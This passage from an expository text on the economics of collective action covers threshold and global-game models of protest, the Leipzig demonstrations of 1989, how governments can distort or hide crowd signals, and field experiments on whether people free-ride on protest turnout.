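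Grafenhofer and Kuhle apply their model to the crowd that gathers before protesters clash with riot police. Bystanders who see a large crowd may join it, and protesters who see a small one may go home. Their example is the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021, which protesters began by gathering at rallies around Washington. While such a crowd is forming, precise private observations of it can create several equilibria. The size of a march that ended last week is mainly evidence about the regime, because people can no longer join or leave it.

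### Cascades without beliefs

Sociologists had a simpler theory before global games. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot, although the two groups are almost identical.

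Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used a similar idea to explain why revolutions surprise people. People who dislike their government hide their views while the opposition looks weak, so a small increase in visible opposition can lead many of them to join it. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied this to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people's silence had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

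The next table shows how little warning there may be. People's thresholds are shares of the population, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and the square starts empty.

| Average threshold | Final turnout |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7% |
| 27% | 1.8% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 24% | almost 100% |

As the average threshold falls from 30% to 25%, turnout grows by about three percentage points. When the average threshold falls to 24%, almost everybody joins.

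When the average threshold is 25%, there are three steady states, with turnouts of about 4%, 9% and almost 100%. A crowd that starts from nothing stops growing at about 4%. When the average threshold is 24%, the two lower steady states no longer exist, so the crowd keeps growing. This jump therefore does not require people to switch between equilibria. But at 25%, an event that brought 10% of people into the square at once would also set off a full revolt.

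This table uses the same formula as the earlier example of depositors glimpsing a queue, in which a queue of size A became one of size Φ((A − θ)/σ_z) because people misjudged its length. In the protest case, people see the crowd exactly but differ in how willing they are to join, with an average threshold of θ and a standard deviation of σ_z. Turnout figures alone could not distinguish the two explanations.

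The theories differ in where the thresholds come from. Granovetter takes them as given, so his model cannot predict how they would change if, for example, the penalties for protesting doubled. In the equilibrium models, people choose the best cutoff given the cost of protesting, the quality of their information and what they expect others to do. The same people can therefore have different cutoffs in different equilibria. People in a threshold model also do not look ahead. Someone with a threshold of 10% stays home when 9% are in the square, even if many more are certain to arrive within the hour.

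### Leipzig, 1989

In June 1953, about 500,000 East Germans took part in a revolt, which the regime crushed. Mass demonstrations then disappeared until 1989. On 4 September 1989, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig with banners calling for an open country. Lohmann (1997) reports in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that people demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September, and that turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

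Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations that took place in Leipzig in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She interpreted them as an informational cascade, in which each crowd publicly revealed some of what people had privately known about the regime. The size of a crowd is informative only relative to what people expected. If everyone knows that 2,000 committed activists will march whatever happens, a march of 2,000 reveals nothing. A march of 10,000 shows that many people who are not activists are unhappy enough to march. But if everyone expected 50,000, a march of 30,000 suggests that the movement is weaker than it seemed.

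People in Leipzig observed past actions, because each Monday's crowd had gone home before the next one formed. In the models of repeated attacks, the regime's survival discourages another attempt unless people learn that the last one was surprisingly large. The crowds grew even though the regime survived each Monday that autumn. Larger turnouts than people had expected could explain this growth, and so could a fall in c as people saw marchers come home unharmed.

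The turnout figures cannot show whether East Germany had several equilibria. The regime might have collapsed in the same way because thresholds gradually fell, because people learned about it within a single equilibrium, or because they moved from one equilibrium to another.

### When the regime controls the view

A government can distort what people see, but this works better when the distortion is hidden and achieves nothing when people know about it. For example, if viewers know that state television shows every crowd at half its true size, they double the size they see.

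In the attack game with c = 0.3 and σ_x = 0.1, suppose the regime can secretly make itself look 0.2 stronger to everybody. Doing so slightly lowers its payoff, so it does this only if it would otherwise fall and looking stronger would save it.

| What the regime does | The regime falls if θ is below |
|---|---|
| Shows its true strength | 0.70 |
| Always adds 0.2, and citizens know this | 0.70 |
| Adds 0.2 when this will save it, and citizens do not suspect | 0.54 |
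| Adds 0.2 when this will save it, and citizens know that it may | 0.14 |

The regime is safest when citizens know about the trick. They realise that any regime they could only just bring down will use it and survive. The marginal citizen then sees less chance of success and stays at home, which lets even weaker regimes survive by using the trick. This continues until only regimes with θ below 0.14 fall. There is still only one cutoff equilibrium, so the distortion changes how often revolts succeed without making them less predictable. The example assumes that the regime knows its own strength exactly. Chris Edmond studied this kind of hidden manipulation in a 2013 model. Cantoni and colleagues list it among many models that assume people are more willing to protest when others do.

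A government can also hide the crowd, by censoring photographs or shutting down phone networks. In the model of private glimpses, seeing each other makes attacks succeed more often when protesting is fairly safe and less often when it is dangerous, so hiding the crowd protects the regime only in the first case. If protesting is dangerous (c = 0.7), a regime with θ = 0.2 survives when people can see the crowd fairly well (σ_z = 0.4) but falls when they can hardly see it. Cautious people stay at home if they see that the crowd is thin, whereas people who can't see the crowd have to rely on their own sense that the regime is weak. If people could see the crowd even better, there could be several equilibria. Hiding it would then prevent a surprise revolt, but it would also remove the chance that a weak regime survives because people see empty streets.

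Rumours are harder to suppress, and they can be evidence about both θ and A. Suppose someone hears that soldiers will refuse to fire, and thinks the rumour is equally likely to be true or invented. Each of their friends has a 70% chance of believing it if it is true and a 40% chance if it is invented. If three friends independently believe it, the chance that it is true rises from 50% to 84%. The person also learns that three more people may be willing to march.

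An internet or phone shutdown is itself a public signal, because everyone loses their connection at the same moment and can infer that the government is worried. People who want to know what is happening may also have to go outside, where they add to the crowd. Egypt's government cut off most internet access and mobile phone service on 28 January 2011, and President Mubarak resigned two weeks later. But large protests were already under way, so this sequence cannot show that the shutdown made them grow.

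Broader evidence on communication networks is mixed. *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) cites two studies. Manacorda and Tesei found that mobile phone coverage in Africa between 1998 and 2012 helped people to mobilise, but only during economic downturns. Enikolopov and co-authors found that the spread of the social network VK increased protest in Russia in 2011. Both studies compare places with more and less access to a network over time. A sudden shutdown may have different effects, because it angers people and reveals something about the government.

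### Does a larger turnout attract people?

All these models assume that people are more willing to join when they expect others to, which makes their choices what economists call strategic complements. People might instead free-ride, staying at home because they expect enough others to go. Their choices would then be strategic substitutes.

These are difficult to tell apart by observing a protest, because whatever brings out one person may also bring out their friends. Cantoni and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with students at a Hong Kong university before the July 1 march of 2016. A week before the march, the students said whether they planned to go and guessed how many of the others did. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two-thirds of them the true figure, which was 17%. Two weeks afterwards, 1,234 students reported whether they had marched.

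| Student's earlier guess | Effect of being told 17% on expected turnout | Marched, not told | Marched, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Up 4.5 points | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | Down 9.5 points | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more of the others planned to go than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Their decisions to march were therefore strategic substitutes. The most obvious flaws in the design would have produced the opposite result, since hearing that a march was popular could have made the cause seem better or made students feel that the researchers approved of it.

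Only 37 students marched, however, so the size of the effect is uncertain, especially because one comparison group contained a single marcher. Cantoni and colleagues repeatedly reassigned students to the two groups at random and found that chance alone would rarely produce differences this large.

Students expected a larger march to have a better chance of success but also a higher risk of a crackdown, and that risk may have deterred them. They may also have thought that enough others would go without them. A third explanation is that joining a small march is a clearer sign of commitment. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had thought had more politically extreme friends than other marchers.

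Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, question whether the experiment measured the right beliefs. Students earned a bonus if their guess was within two percentage points of the truth, so their best strategy was to report the turnout they thought most likely (the mode). But their decision to march should depend on the average turnout they expected (the mean). A student might think 14% most likely, but give high turnouts enough weight that their mean is 27%. If this student is told 17%, their reported guess rises while their mean falls. If they then stay at home, their behaviour looks like free-riding but is consistent with strategic complements. In simulations based on the students' answers, such reversals affected about 35% of beliefs.

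This objection is much more convincing for students who guessed too low than for those who guessed too high. The simulations use beta distributions with a single peak, in which the mean always lies between the mode and 50%. A student whose mode is between 17% and 50% must therefore have a mean above 17%, so being told 17% lowers both. Yet marching increased most among students who guessed too high. Canen and Chakraborty also give an example with a different kind of distribution, in which students think 30% is the most likely turnout but have a mean of only 16.45%. Such students would also have to consider very low turnouts quite likely.

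Jarke-Neuert and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities before the climate strike of 20 September 2019. They told a random two-thirds what share of respondents in their city planned to go or were leaning towards it (between 32% and 37%). This raised expected turnout by about four percentage points among people who had underestimated the share, and lowered it by nearly six among the rest. About 11% took part. People's own probability of going fell by about 0.67 percentage points for each additional point of turnout they expected.

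People who expected a high turnout were slightly more likely to go, so without the random information, the data would have suggested the opposite. Enthusiasm for the cause may have raised both their expectations and their likelihood of going. The researchers did not pay for accurate guesses, so it is unclear whether people reported a mean, a mode or something else. But the result makes it less likely that the Hong Kong finding was due to chance.

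In Chile, by contrast, high-school students were more likely to skip school during the 2011 protests when more of their past and present classmates did. González (2020), in *Collective action in networks*, used daily attendance records for more than 500,000 students. On 16 June, a day of national protest, 21% of students were absent from schools that stayed open, compared with an average of 7% the year before. González reconstructed each student's network from their classmates over the years, then compared similar students at the same school whose networks had differed in their exposure to an early university protest.

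Skipping school that day lowered students' grades and made them a third more likely to repeat the year. But González could not tell which absent students had marched. The peer effect was stronger in small networks and did not depend on mobile internet coverage, so he suspected that it came more from conformity than from information about the protest.

The effect was also less than one for one, meaning that a one-percentage-point rise in the share of a student's network who skipped school raised the student's own probability of skipping by less than one point. In González's model, there is only one equilibrium if this is true for every student at every level of participation. But the estimate is an average, and the response could be much stronger at some levels. In the working paper, *Collective Action in Networks* (2018), students skipped school only when more than 40% of their network did.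 In the published article, the effect also increases sharply once a majority is absent. Near such a tipping point, the response could exceed one for one, which would make several equilibria possible.

The Chilean and Hong Kong results may be compatible. The Hong Kong experiment changed only what students believed about turnout. A student whose friends skip school may also learn about the protest from them, want their company or fear missing out. So the same person might be less willing to protest if many strangers are going, but more willing if their friends are.

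### What free-riding does to the models

In the attack game, a player who stays out gets nothing, even if the attack succeeds. That is reasonable for a currency speculator, but people who stay at home during a revolution also live under the new government. They therefore gain from joining only if their own presence decides the outcome. With a continuum of players, the chance of that is zero, so nobody would accept any risk or hardship to protest. The attack game therefore describes a protest only if taking part brings some additional benefit. Cantoni and colleagues mention several that earlier theorists proposed, including safety in a larger crowd, the satisfaction of joining a successful protest and better treatment under the new regime.

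If people are always less willing to join when they expect a larger crowd, only one turnout can match their expectations, so there is only one steady state. A precise view of the crowd then stabilises turnout, because people join when the crowd is small and some go home when it is large.

The German estimate shows roughly how much difference this makes. Suppose a scandal would bring an extra 10% of the population out to protest if nobody changed their expectations about others.

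| Effect of one extra point of expected turnout | Final increase in turnout |
|---|---|
| −0.67 points (the German estimate) | 6 points |
| None | 10 points |
| +0.67 points | 30 points |

If the effect were greater than one, turnout would keep growing until the effect weakened, and several steady states would be possible. When the effect is negative, free-riding offsets part of any increase in motivation. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues conclude that the climate movement may have been close to its maximum size before the pandemic.

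A game with free-riding can still have several equilibria. In an example by Lohmann, a regime falls if at least three of ten people revolt. Everyone gains 1 if it falls, and each person has a private cost of protesting, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A person therefore joins if their cost is lower than the chance that exactly two of the other nine join.

| Chance that each other person joins | Chance that one more person decides the outcome |
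|---|---|
| 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 50% | 7% |

When few people are likely to revolt, a higher chance that others will join makes joining more worthwhile. Once that chance is above about 22%, further increases make joining less worthwhile. There are three equilibria, in which each person joins with a probability of 0, 3.6% or 28%. The regime falls about 57% of the time in the third, but almost never in the other two. People's choices can therefore be complements when a movement is starting and substitutes once it is established. An experiment that finds free-riding at one expected turnout cannot show whether people would free-ride at a much lower one.

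Lohmann used this example against a theory by the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and his co-authors, who argued that East Germans protested because they overestimated their own influence. In her model, some people protest even if they judge their influence correctly. Overestimating it by 10% raises participation only from 28% to 30% in the most active equilibrium, and lowers it slightly in the middle one. She also doubted surveys from late 1990, since people who had just seen a revolution succeed would naturally say that their actions had mattered. Opp replied that the surveys were better evidence of what protesters thought than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions.

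A person's actual chance of being decisive in a crowd of 300,000 is tiny, so neither side can easily use it to explain such a turnout. Lohmann acknowledges that the real challenge for theories of self-interested protest is to explain these huge turnouts, rather than why anyone protests at all. Safety in numbers, duty or the company of friends may explain them better. If these motives grow stronger as the crowd grows, people's choices can again be complements at high turnouts.

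The kind of protest probably matters too. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues describe a model by Shadmehr in which people free-ride when a movement's aims are modest, but are more willing to join if others do when the aim is to overthrow the whole political order. Cantoni and colleagues expect free-riding in long-running movements under partly democratic governments. They think turnout by others may mainly encourage people to join in a single confrontation that will end with either the dictator or the movement defeated. The evidence of free-riding therefore comes from the kind of protest in which it is most likely. Researchers could run these experiments because everyone knew the date of the protest in advance, which is seldom true of a revolution.
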